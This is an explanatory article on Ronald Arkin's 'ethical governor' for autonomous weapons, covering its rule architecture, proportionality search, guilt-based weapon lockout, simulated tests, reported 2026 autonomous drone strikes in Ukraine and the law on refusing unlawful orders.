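# Ethical governors for military robots: machines designed to refuse unethical orders

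## What is an ethical governor, and what counts as refusing an order?

An ethical governor is a software component that checks a military robot's intended use of force against the laws of war and the rules of its mission, and blocks whatever those rules forbid. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his group built a prototype in 2009 and tested it in simulation. They also built a responsibility advisor, an interface that explains the machine's rules and refusals to an operator and records a human's acceptance of responsibility. They intended both for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A soldier can refuse to fire, but nobody is in that position when an autonomous weapon fires, so the governor is meant to restore the possibility of refusal in software.

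In this work, "autonomous" means only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand. In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), Arkin contrasted this meaning, which roboticists use, with that of philosophers, who take autonomy to include free will and moral agency, which robots do not have. A commander still sets the mission, but no human picks the particular target or confirms the shot. Weapons that come close to this are not new. Arkin lists close-in weapon systems (automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles), cruise missiles and mines among the weapons whose users are responsible for lethal force they do not directly supervise. He also cites a 2015 count of at least 30 states that had or were developing such a system.

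### The rules a governor has to apply

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. They forbid, for example, killing a soldier who has surrendered. Distinction, which Arkin's papers call "discrimination", requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, so they may target a tank but not a school bus. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage, so a commander may not destroy an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof. The duty to take precautions in attack requires the attacker to verify the target and look for ways to spare civilians, for instance by bombing a munitions factory at night, when the workers have gone home.

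Rules of engagement are a military's own directives on when and how its units may use force, and they are often stricter than the laws of war. A patrol may have orders to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, although the law would let it attack enemy soldiers on sight.

Some of these rules are much easier to turn into code than others. "Do not fire outside this area" can be translated almost directly. "Excessive" is harder because applying it means comparing lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. More generally, Arkin conceded in his chapter for UNODA that ethical and legal codes are abstract, that their conditions are open to interpretation, and that two rules can conflict in a given case with nothing to settle which takes precedence.

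### Between the decision and the weapon

The name comes from James Watt's steam engine governor, a pair of weights that spun on a shaft driven by the engine. When the engine ran too fast, the weights swung outward and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine down. The governor kept the speed within limits that somebody had set in advance, but it did not determine what work the engine did.

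Arkin's governor stands in the same relation to a robot. The robot's controller turns sensor readings into a proposed action, and its actuators, such as motors, control surfaces and the weapon release, carry the action out. The governor sits between the two so that every proposed use of lethal force has to pass through it. It checks the proposal against stored rules and sensor data about the target and its surroundings, including how certain the identification is. If no prohibition applies, the mission requires the attack, and the expected collateral damage is acceptable, the governor passes the proposal to the actuators. Otherwise it substitutes a non-lethal action. In the prototype, the robot went back to its mission. The governor also tells the robot's planning software and the operator which rules blocked the proposal, so that either can look for another plan.

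A component in this position can only filter the attacks that the controller proposes, not start its own. It does not need to know how the controller arrived at a proposal, so the Georgia Tech group could describe it as a bolt-on part, usable even on robots that do no planning and merely react to what they sense. But it depends heavily on the sensors. If the perception software labels a farmer with a shovel as a fighter with a rifle, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still produce a false permission, meaning that it allows an unlawful attack. (The opposite error, a false refusal, blocks a lawful one.) Arkin's group knew this and stated as a major assumption of their work that accurate target identification would become possible.

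Calling the component "ethical" also overstates what it contains. The prototype's rules came from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and it had no moral theory for cases they didn't cover. It would allow an attack that was lawful and within the mission's rules but still wrong.

### Three meanings of "refusal"

A machine refuses, in the sense used here, when it does not carry out an order or an action because its rules do not permit it. A malfunction, such as a missile failing to launch because of a bad fuse, is not a refusal. Refusal in this sense covers three rather different events.

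In one case, the governor blocks an attack that the robot itself proposed, as the 2009 prototype does. Suppose a drone is patrolling an area in which it may attack enemy vehicles, and its onboard controller proposes to fire on a vehicle next to a church. One of the stored prohibitions rules out attacks close to cultural landmarks, so the governor blocks the shot. No human asked for this particular attack, so the governor has not disobeyed anyone.

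Refusing can also mean declining an order that a human has given. An officer tells the drone to strike a certain house, the drone's rules forbid it, and the drone reports that it will not fire. Arkin's group claims the design can do this too, and it requires little beyond the ability to block the robot's own proposals. The governor's rules include prohibitions, which forbid an attack under stated conditions, and obligations, which state when the mission requires one. Obligations come from human commanders, so an order to strike a house can enter the machine as an obligation. The governor checks prohibitions first and treats them as inviolable, so it refuses the order if a prohibition forbids the strike.

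However, the governor examines only lethal actions by its own robot. It would not check an order to send a hospital's coordinates to an artillery battery, because the robot itself would not be firing. The prototype therefore lacked the wider ability to decline orders in general, as a conscientious soldier might. Which orders a machine ought to decline is a separate question.

The remaining kind of refusal is ignoring an order to stop. Popular fears about disobedient robots mostly concern this kind, and Arkin's group excludes it. In their design, a human can halt the weapon even when the governor would permit it to fire, using a command called a negative override. (An operator can also force an attack through after a refusal, using a positive override, so a refusal in this design is not necessarily final.) A machine that blocks its own attack or declines a human's does not fire, while one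 that ignores a stop command keeps shooting. This difference makes a right to refuse much easier to defend than a general right to disobey, although holding fire can also harm people if the blocked shot would have protected them.

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports an online survey of robotics researchers, policymakers, military personnel and the general public that closed in October 2007. In it, 59% of respondents would give an autonomous robot the right to refuse orders it judged unethical. Arkin took this as an admission, in a sense, that ethical conduct may matter more than human control. That reading seems a little strong, because 56% of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations, and people who object to such a robot have good reason to want it to refuse orders. The typical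 respondent was also an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to technology, so the results are weak evidence of what soldiers or the public at large think.

### Where the idea came from

The US Army Research Office paid for the survey and the governor under a single contract. Arkin's final report, dated September 2009, calls the work a three-year project, although the form on its cover lists only five months in 2006. The project aimed to gauge opinion on lethal robots and to build what the report calls an artificial "conscience" into a robot's controller. By 2007 the group had worked out the architecture on paper. In 2009 it produced a working governor, as software for a simulated fixed-wing drone, together with the responsibility advisor and a model of guilt that altered the robot's behaviour. The report carries the usual notice that its views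 are not Army policy, and the funding doesn't show that the Army meant to field the result.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin says he expects robots to break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, though not to behave perfectly. A robot does not have to protect itself, so when it is unsure whether someone is a fighter, it can wait and risk being shot. It can also operate without anger or panic. Arkin hopes that robots will avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to the story they already believe. He mentions this as a partial cause of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots could have better sensors and combine information from many sources faster, and that soldiers might behave better beside a robot that reports what it sees.

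For the human side of the comparison he relied on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on the mental health and battlefield ethics of soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq. Some of the answers, as Arkin reproduces them, differ between the two services:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
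| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

Across both services, about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Well over a third thought torture was permissible to save a comrade or to get important information, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Just under 10% reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the mission done. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

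The anger finding bears most directly on Arkin's argument, since it links misconduct to something a machine can lack. Much of the rest records attitudes, and all of it comes from what troops were willing to say about themselves. More importantly, the figures show that soldiers often fall short of the law, but they are not evidence that a robot would follow it more closely. That depends first on whether the robot can tell a combatant from a civilian, which Arkin listed among the "daunting problems" still open. A pilot who flies a drone over Afghanistan from Nevada is also in no danger, so freedom from fear is not unique to autonomous weapons. Arkin replies that distance numbs people to the killing.

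His own list of the causes of war crimes also includes several that have nothing to do with a soldier's temper, such as unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure from above for a high body count. Elsewhere he names the killing of civilians because it serves a strategy. A calm and fully obedient machine would carry out such a policy more reliably than frightened conscripts. To improve on soldiers here, the robot has to be able to refuse a human's order, so the case for building it depends on the ability that the prototype demonstrated least.

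### Autonomous weapons in use by the end of 2026

People still disagree about whether such weapons would be safer. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) reports that some experts think they would be, while the International Committee of the Red Cross vehemently opposes AI weapons with no human involved.

The main reported cases of killing by weapons of this kind are two attacks in Ukraine, and the evidence for one is stronger than for the other. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants in a test near Bakhmut in 2024. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who said that piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування,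 під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* treats it as unconfirmed, and quotes a Ukrainian commander whose pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. The evidence is better for the second case, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, because investigators had the wreckage. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, summarises a New York Times investigation in which several experts said that the AI system, not a human commander, made the final decision to strike. Investigators recovered an Nvidia minicomputer, which alone would prove little, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that forensic analysis found no link to an operator. Without a link, it is hard to see how a human could have confirmed the target. Russia has not acknowledged the incident. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former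 defence minister, has said that Ukraine also tested self-targeting systems in Crimea, without civilian casualties. Neither Yildirim nor Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions anything on board the Russian drone that could have refused the attack. It is not clear that a governor would have saved the victims, because the drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station and exploded when it hit a wall on the way. A rule against attacking the station might have kept the drone away, but a check on the target could not have prevented the crash. These accounts document no fielded weapon with a governor, and in 2017 Arkin, writing for UNODA, thought that ethical software of any kind was "likely a decade or two away" from the battlefield.

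## How does the governor decide whether an attack is permitted?

The 2009 governor permits an attack only when four conditions are met. The sensors must have identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition can apply, at least one obligation must require the attack, and an available weapon must be able to carry it out without too much harm to civilians. Arkin's group wrote this rule as an algorithm and tested it on an armed fixed-wing drone in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's simulator for robot missions. They deliberately made the drone's controller propose attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint in the tests had to come from the governor.

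### From sensor data to a verdict

Suppose the controller proposes to fire on an enemy truck parked near a hospital. The proposal goes to the governor's evidence generator, along with sensor data on the target, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence. The generator turns these into short statements, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It puts them on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the rest of the governor can read. The governor produces new statements and reapplies the rules each time the controller proposes an attack, so a proposal to fire on the truck after it has driven away from the hospital gets a new verdict.

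Next, the constraint marshaller fetches every active rule from memory, and the constraint interpreter compares the rules' conditions with the statements on the blackboard. In the prototype, the interpreter was a logic program written in Lisp, though the group thought a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace it without changing the rest of the design. If the rules allow the attack, the collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the harm acceptable. The last component, the lethality permitter, sits between the controller and the actuators. It lets a permissible attack through, but substitutes the non-lethal action if the interpreter sends a suppression message.

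Most of this reasoning uses true-or-false statements, but the sensor data is not initially in that form. For each thing the sensors detect, the design relies on perception software to supply a pair (p, λ), where p is a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ measures the certainty of that classification. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. Whenever λ < τ, the robot's response is ∅, meaning that it does nothing (Arkin and Briggs 2010, *Governing Lethal Behavior*). It can then manoeuvre to get a better look.

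Once a target's certainty passes the threshold τ, the remaining doubt no longer affects the calculation. If τ is 0.90, targets with certainties of 0.91 and 0.99 both yield the statement "target discriminated", and no later step in the algorithm applies stricter limits to the less certain one. Even if the scores are accurate, nine in every hundred targets with a score of 0.91 are misidentified. The group had also not decided how outside intelligence should raise or lower λ, though it expected the method to be probabilistic.

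### What a rule looks like in memory

The group's example of a stored rule is the prohibition that protects cultural property:

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Determines how the interpreter treats the rule |
| Origin | Laws of war | Shows people where the rule comes from |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition | Labels the rule for the operator |
| Full description | Bans attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science | Explains the rule at length |
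| Activity | Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark | Gives the condition that the interpreter tests |

In the general format, each rule also has a classification, such as discrimination or military necessity, so that the interpreter can process the rules in order.

Neither description affects the verdict. The interpreter uses the type and the logical form, which here joins two statements with AND. This logic is quite simple. Philosophers have developed a more elaborate kind, deontic logic, which has special operators for obligation and permission. The group's design drawings mention it, but the prototype didn't use it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner argue in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that ordinary logic is enough because the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly which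 actions they require or forbid. They would save deontic logic for deeper reasoning in fields such as healthcare.

The example also shows how a rule can change when it is translated from text to code. The full description bans attacks *on* cultural property, but the logical form blocks an attack on any identified target *near* it. The drone therefore cannot attack a tank beside a museum, even if it could destroy the tank without damaging the museum. Because the coded rule is stricter than the written one, it leads to false refusals and gives an enemy who learns of it a reason to park beside museums. Somebody must also decide what distance counts as "near". That decision is not in the record, because it belongs to the software that produces the statement.

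The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that stay the same across missions, which come from the laws of war and a military's standing rules of engagement. Changing the laws of war stored there requires "two-key" permission, so no one can do it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for a particular operation, which a commander must be able to rewrite quickly because the boundaries of a kill zone may move overnight. Separating the two makes it hard for an officer loading a new mission to delete the ban on attacking hospitals, whether by accident or under pressure.

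The separation also means that none of the machine's permanent rules requires it to attack anyone, because obligations exist only in short-term memory. However, the activity field can switch a rule off without deleting it, and the group also meant this field to register operators' overrides. The two-key lock would therefore have to protect both the field and the text of the rule.

### The decision rule in symbols

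Let F be the set of active prohibitions, O the set of active obligations and E the statements on the blackboard. Write c(E) for the condition of a rule c, tested against those statements. Let H(w, x) be the harm the estimator expects from using weapon w at release position x, and let h(N) be the most harm that is acceptable for a target of military necessity N. The governor permits the attack only if:

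1. λ ≥ τ, so the identification is certain enough;
2. c(E) is false for every c in F, so no prohibition applies;
3. c(E) is true for at least one c in O, so an obligation requires the attack;
4. H(w, x) ≤ h(N) for some w and x that would neutralise the target and violate no prohibition, so a proportionate option exists.

The algorithm runs only while the robot has authorisation to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility. It checks prohibitions first, and if any applies, the attack is ruled out, however many obligations also apply. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot notifies friendly forces so that they can take a prisoner. In other cases where an attack is prohibited, it holds fire and reports, and the planning software looks for another plan. The group's first written version of the algorithm had no branch for a failed search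 for a proportionate option, so it went straight on to the attack, although the prototype did suppress the attack in that case. The version in Arkin and colleagues' later overview includes the missing branch.

The governor is unusual in permitting an attack only when an obligation requires it. People normally assume that an act is allowed if no rule forbids it, and the laws of war mostly treat attacks on enemy combatants this way, so a soldier may fire on them but does not have to. The governor refuses in cases where a soldier would have a choice. If the mission's rules only require attacks on convoys, the governor will not permit an attack on a lone enemy tank in the middle of the kill zone, even with no civilians nearby. The requirement keeps the weapon from attacking every lawful target it comes across, and it ties each attack to something a commander asked for. How much restraint this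 adds depends on how the commander writes the obligations. In one of the group's tests, the obligation was to engage enemy convoys, so every enemy convoy met the requirement.

Not firing is therefore the default, which fits Arkin's argument that a robot can wait because it has no need to protect itself. But the default protects people only against some kinds of missing information. If nobody has loaded any obligations, condition 3 fails and the robot cannot attack at all. If nobody has loaded any prohibitions, condition 2 holds automatically, because there is nothing to violate. Similarly, missing evidence about what the target is stops an attack, but missing evidence about its surroundings does not. If the map omits a cemetery, for example, the evidence generator has no grounds for stating that the target is near one, so the prohibition presumably comes out false and the governor moves on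 to the next test.

### Proportionality as a search

The prototype avoided weighing civilian harm against military advantage during the mission by having people settle the comparison beforehand, in a table. Each target has a military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), which reflects how much its neutralisation matters to the mission. For each level of expected collateral damage, the table gives whether the governor may allow the attack:

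| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Arkin's group calls these values purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to criticize the group for any single cell. The table's structure matters more. It does not define how many deaths count as "low" or "medium", so a military using such a table would have to set those numbers. In the bottom row, where a target scores 5, the governor never classifies the harm as excessive. The legal ban has no exemption for very important targets, so a lawful version would need an upper limit on harm for them too.

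The collateral damage estimator then looks for an attack that stays within the table. It starts with the weapon that is most effective against the target and goes through the release positions from which this weapon would neutralise it. For each position it tests the prohibitions again, this time against the predicted blast, and discards the position if the blast would, for example, damage a hospital. For the remaining positions it estimates what the group calls "carnage", which covers structural damage as well as casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly forces. It keeps the position with the least carnage:

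x*(w) = the permissible position x at which H(w, x) is smallest

If H(w, x*) is acceptable for the target's military necessity, the search stops and the governor permits the attack with that weapon from that position. If H(w, x*) is too high, or if every position violates a prohibition, the estimator moves to the next most effective weapon and starts again. If no weapons are left, the governor refuses. Ranking the positions by a single number requires someone to choose how many damaged buildings are as bad as a death.

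The estimates of harm come from simple circles around the point of impact. For an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles, the group used these figures, which are hypothetical as well:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for noncombatant casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
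| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (a 500-pound guided bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

This procedure minimises harm for each weapon separately, not across all of them. Suppose that the bomb would kill at least one civilian wherever it fell, that the table's limit allows this, and that a missile would kill none. The search accepts the bomb without evaluating the missile. Trying the bomb first is defensible because the missile would probably fail, and a failed attack lets the enemy escape or has to be repeated.

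The governor's search stops at the first weapon with a tolerable number of civilian casualties, which falls short of the principle that Arkin and colleagues want it to embody. Under the medieval principle of double effect, an attacker may be excused for civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend. The group instead uses the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which demands more. As Arkin and colleagues explain it, the attacker must deliberately reduce civilian casualties as far as possible. Comparing the best position for every weapon before choosing would be closer to Walzer's idea, but someone would then have to decide how much military effectiveness to give up to spare a life.

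### The cemetery and the convoy

The group described two tests of the governor in detail. In both, the drone flew a fixed route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It was authorised to attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. One zone contained a cemetery, and the other a hospital and an apartment building.

In the cemetery test, which Arkin and colleagues say they modelled loosely on a real event, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the controller proposes to attack them. The evidence generator produces four statements: the target is discriminated, it is a gathering of soldiers, it is inside a kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark, because the prototype counts a cemetery as a cultural landmark. The identification is certain enough, so condition 1 holds. Condition 2 fails because the cultural-property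 prohibition is true, with both halves of its logical form on the blackboard. The governor suppresses the attack without reaching the obligations or the table, and the drone resumes its mission.

The governor blocked the attack because of the place, though many people would approve of the refusal because it spares a funeral. None of the rules the group lists for the test mentions funerals or mourners. If the same soldiers had buried their comrade in an open field inside the kill zone, the cultural-property prohibition would not have applied and the governor would have gone on to the next test. Any civilian mourners would then have counted only as collateral damage.

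In the harder convoy test, the drone identifies a small enemy convoy in the other kill zone, with the hospital a short distance to the west, the crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The identification is again certain enough. No prohibition applies at this stage, because the hospital rule forbids attacking a hospital but does not mention targets near one. An attack on a convoy this close to a cemetery would have been prohibited. The obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the remaining step is to find a proportionate option.

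The estimator starts with the bomb and rejects release positions where the blast would damage the hospital, because those violate a prohibition. It also rejects positions where the blast would damage the apartment building. No listed rule protects apartment buildings as such, but the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. Eventually it finds a position where the blast would damage neither building. The governor permits the attack, although the taxi is still inside the blast and its occupants may die.

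By the group's own figures, an apartment building 1,500 feet from the impact would be undamaged, but its residents would be well within the 2,000-foot radius for noncombatant casualties. The group reports that civilian casualties would stay low and mentions only the taxi, so presumably the building was further away or the simulation used different figures. The test also shows a drawback of trying the most effective weapon first. A missile's radius for noncombatant casualties is only 20 feet, so using missiles might well have spared the taxi. All four missiles together would have had a 59% chance of stopping the convoy, if each had an independent 20% chance, compared with 90% for a single bomb. Proportionality is supposed to settle questions such as whether that difference justifies a death in the taxi, but the algorithm did not have to make that comparison in this test.

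The group is also inconsistent about the convoy's importance. It gives targets in the area a military necessity of 2 when setting up the tests, and calls this relatively low. But it calls the necessity moderate when working through the convoy test, which would normally mean 3 on a five-point scale. The table permits low collateral damage at both levels, and medium damage at 3 but not at 2. The group describes the expected casualties as low, so the governor may drop the bomb in either case, and the discrepancy is probably a slip.

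If the taxi held a family of five and the military counted five deaths as medium, the governor would permit the bomb at a necessity of 3. At a necessity of 2, it would reject the bomb and try a missile, and it would hold fire if no permissible attack remained. The family's survival would then depend on one point in a score that somebody gave the convoy, or convoys in general, before the drone saw the taxi. A human commander also has to judge a target's importance and may do so carelessly, so this dependence doesn't make the governor worse. But a commander who sees the taxi can reconsider how important the convoy is, and the governor has no way to revise its score.

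In these tests, the simulator gave the drone correctly identified soldiers and vehicles and the location of every protected building. With those inputs, anyone can work out both verdicts on paper. The runs add evidence that the software carries out the rule as written, that the components work together, and that the search can find an acceptable release position if one exists. The published scenarios don't measure how often the governor would wrongly refuse or permit an attack when its information is poor, which could be tested with a simulated camera that sometimes mistook mourners for soldiers. They also include no human pilots facing the same situations, so they cannot support Arkin's claim that robots would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

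Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable target discrimination was still beyond the state of the art in most situations. The project's aims were also modest. According to Communications of the ACM, the Army grant was $300,000 over three years, with the last year for building and testing a proof of concept. The magazine also reported that it was unclear when, or whether, the Defense Department intended to use the system.

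### Restraint before and after the shot

Besides the governor, Arkin's design has one part that acts before the controller makes a proposal and another that acts after the robot has fired.

Ethical behavioural control would build the rules into the controller itself, so that it never proposes an unlawful attack. Formally, for every stimulus s, the response β(s) must lie outside the set of unethical lethal responses. Arkin and Briggs compare this to shovelling less coal into a steam engine instead of waiting for the governor to close the valve. An unlawful attack would have to get past both this control and the governor, but both would rely on the same sensors, so a single misidentification could defeat both. Arkin called his proposals for this part initial thoughts that needed more research, and his final report to the Army does not list it among the components the group implemented.

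The group implemented the ethical adaptor, which takes weapons away from the robot after unexpected harm. The adaptor keeps a running number called "guilt". The group says that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to a variable that changes its behaviour. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin writes that the purpose is to make whatever raised the number less likely to happen again. The formula comes from the psychologists Dirk Smits and Paul De Boeck, who used it to model how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. The group adapted it to calculate an amount of guilt instead of a probability.

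After each attack, the robot estimates the damage it has done, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. The adaptor compares this with the estimate that the governor made before the attack. If d is the actual damage of some type, d̂ the predicted damage and t a tolerance, guilt rises when d − d̂ > t. Criticism from an operator can raise it too. The new total is

V_new = V_old + a(B − θ)

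where θ is a guilt threshold that people set for each robot before the mission, and a is a scaling factor that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. B measures how bad the event was:

B = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + u

Here n₁ is the number of friendly casualties and n₂ is the number of noncombatant casualties. n₃ and n₄ are, respectively, the noncombatant casualties and structural damage beyond what the target's military necessity allowed. Each σ is a weight, and u comes from the operator's input. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

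As guilt accumulates, the adaptor deactivates the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Each class of weapon has its own threshold, and once total guilt exceeds it, that class stays off for the rest of the mission. At maximum guilt, all weapons are off. The robot may stay in the field for reconnaissance, but it cannot attack again until people have reviewed its performance or an operator has intervened.

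Arkin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated helicopter drone that carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, with the maximum guilt set at 100. The drone bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces then report two dead civilians, and the drone's own sensors show a badly damaged civilian building. The weights are infinite for friendly casualties, 1 for each noncombatant casualty, 50 for excess noncombatant casualties and 25 for excess structural damage. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75, and the guilt from the attack is

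0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The calculation treats 0 × ∞ as zero and leaves out θ and u. The result exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor deactivates them. In the other kill zone, the drone has to use a missile and again causes more civilian casualties than it predicted. Guilt reaches 100 and the drone loses its remaining weapons.

The group chose all of these numbers arbitrarily, as placeholders, but the calculation shows how the adaptor works. The two deaths account for only 1.5 points of the total. Another 37.5 are added because the governor had predicted no civilian casualties, and the damaged building adds 18.75. If the governor had predicted the harm correctly, d − d̂ would have been zero and this comparison would have added no guilt. Likewise, in the convoy test, the drone keeps all of its weapons if the taxi's occupants die as predicted.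 The adaptor makes more sense as a check on the governor than as a model of guilt, since people usually feel worse about deaths they saw coming. Repeated surprises suggest that the sensors or the blast figures are wrong, and limiting the robot to a chain gun instead of a bomb reduces the damage that faulty estimates can cause.

Seen that way, the scaling factor is hard to justify. The same attack would add 77 points on a mission of low importance, where a is 1, but only 38.5 on one of high importance, where a is 0.5, even though faulty blast figures are just as faulty on an important mission. The governor also already accounts for military necessity by tolerating more harm when the target is important. The group accepts the weaker reaction so that the robot can carry out high-priority missions, and points out that the adaptor can still only make the robot less destructive over time.

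The adaptor also depends on somebody noticing the harm. In the demonstration, friendly troops happened to be close enough to find the bodies. If a drone attacks where no troops are nearby, civilians buried under a collapsed house might never be counted, and the robot would still be allowed to use its bombs.

Arkin and colleagues concede that their design does not represent compassion directly, partly because psychology offers few models precise enough to program. They contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war shows compassion anyway, since the law already protects civilians and the wounded. This stretches the meaning of compassion a good deal, because the same law can permit the deaths in the taxi. Under their plans, the review after a mission could also turn the causes of unexpected deaths into new prohibitions for later missions, but they had not yet built that part.

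## Which orders should a machine refuse?

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and disobey manifestly unlawful ones, which are orders that any reasonable person would recognise as illegal, such as an order to shoot a bound prisoner. Most proposals for machines that refuse orders start from this rule. But states made the rule for people, who fear prison, act under pressure and mostly have no legal training, so it may not suit a machine.

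### The law of superior orders

Disobedience has long been dangerous for soldiers. The Lieber Code, the US Army's field instructions of 1863, allowed an officer to kill on the spot a soldier who ignored an order to stop committing violence. Under the British Armed Forces Act of 2006, a soldier who disobeys a lawful command can still be imprisoned for up to ten years.

Obeying an order can also be a crime. Under the 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could reduce the punishment because of it. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court, is more lenient. It excuses people who followed an order, but only if they had a legal duty to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

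The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the duty to disobey as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Under its Rule 154, every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under Rule 155, subordinates who obey an order are criminally responsible if they knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so.

States did not agree on a matching protection for people who refuse. A draft article of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the victims of war, would have banned punishing anyone for refusing to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions or the protocol. It did not get the two-thirds majority it needed. A soldier given an order that may be unlawful therefore risks a court martial for disobeying it and a war-crimes trial for obeying it.

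National rules also differ, as two lawyers at the University of Buckingham showed in 2021. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, compared the doctrine of nine states, including these seven:

| State | Guidance on refusing orders |
|---|---|
| United States | Refuse unlawful orders. Obedience is a defence unless the soldier knew, or a person of ordinary sense would have known, that the order was unlawful |
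| United Kingdom | Obey lawful commands and refuse unlawful ones |
| Australia | Ask for clarification of an ambiguous order. If none is available, stay within the laws of war |
| France | Consider the customs of war, the international law of armed conflict and ratified treaties |
| Canada | Refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning those that shock the conscience of every reasonable person |
| Germany | Do not carry out orders that violate human dignity, have no use for service, or that a soldier cannot reasonably be expected to execute |
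| Democratic Republic of the Congo | No duty to obey orders that manifestly infringe human rights, public freedoms or morality |

Grimal and Pollard call the American and British tests narrow because a soldier only has to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. They call the German test wide because it also involves dignity and the purpose of the order.

Two cases show how much this can matter. In 2006, First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he believed the war was unlawful. The American courts would not hear that defence, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A year earlier, Germany's Federal Administrative Court had acquitted a major who refused to work on a NATO information technology project that might have supported the same war. The court held that he could rely on his freedom of conscience and ask for other work. (Both men objected to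 taking part in the war at all, not to an order about how to fight it.)

The German ruling would be hard to copy into software. It protected the major's choice but did not require his colleagues to make the same one. A drone has no conscience, so its designers have to program it either to refuse such orders or to carry them out.

### From a soldier's duty to a machine's design

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They cite a US Air Force pamphlet under which members of the armed forces have to obey only lawful orders, and they apply the same principle to robots. They also consider the objection that a robot may be unable to understand an order's consequences, and reply that military law already excuses soldiers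 who could not have known that an order was unlawful. A robot's "beliefs" are rules and data that people gave it and can inspect, so responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it.

This argument doesn't establish that the robot itself has a duty. A robot is not a member of the armed forces, and an excuse is only useful to someone who could otherwise face punishment. Arkin and his co-authors also extend the argument from unlawful orders to unethical ones, although the pamphlet covers only unlawful orders. A sounder version would start with the people who build and deploy the robot. A state may not murder prisoners with rifles or with robots, so these people have good reason to make sure that the robot will not carry out an order to do so, and the "right to refuse" is then shorthand for this design requirement.

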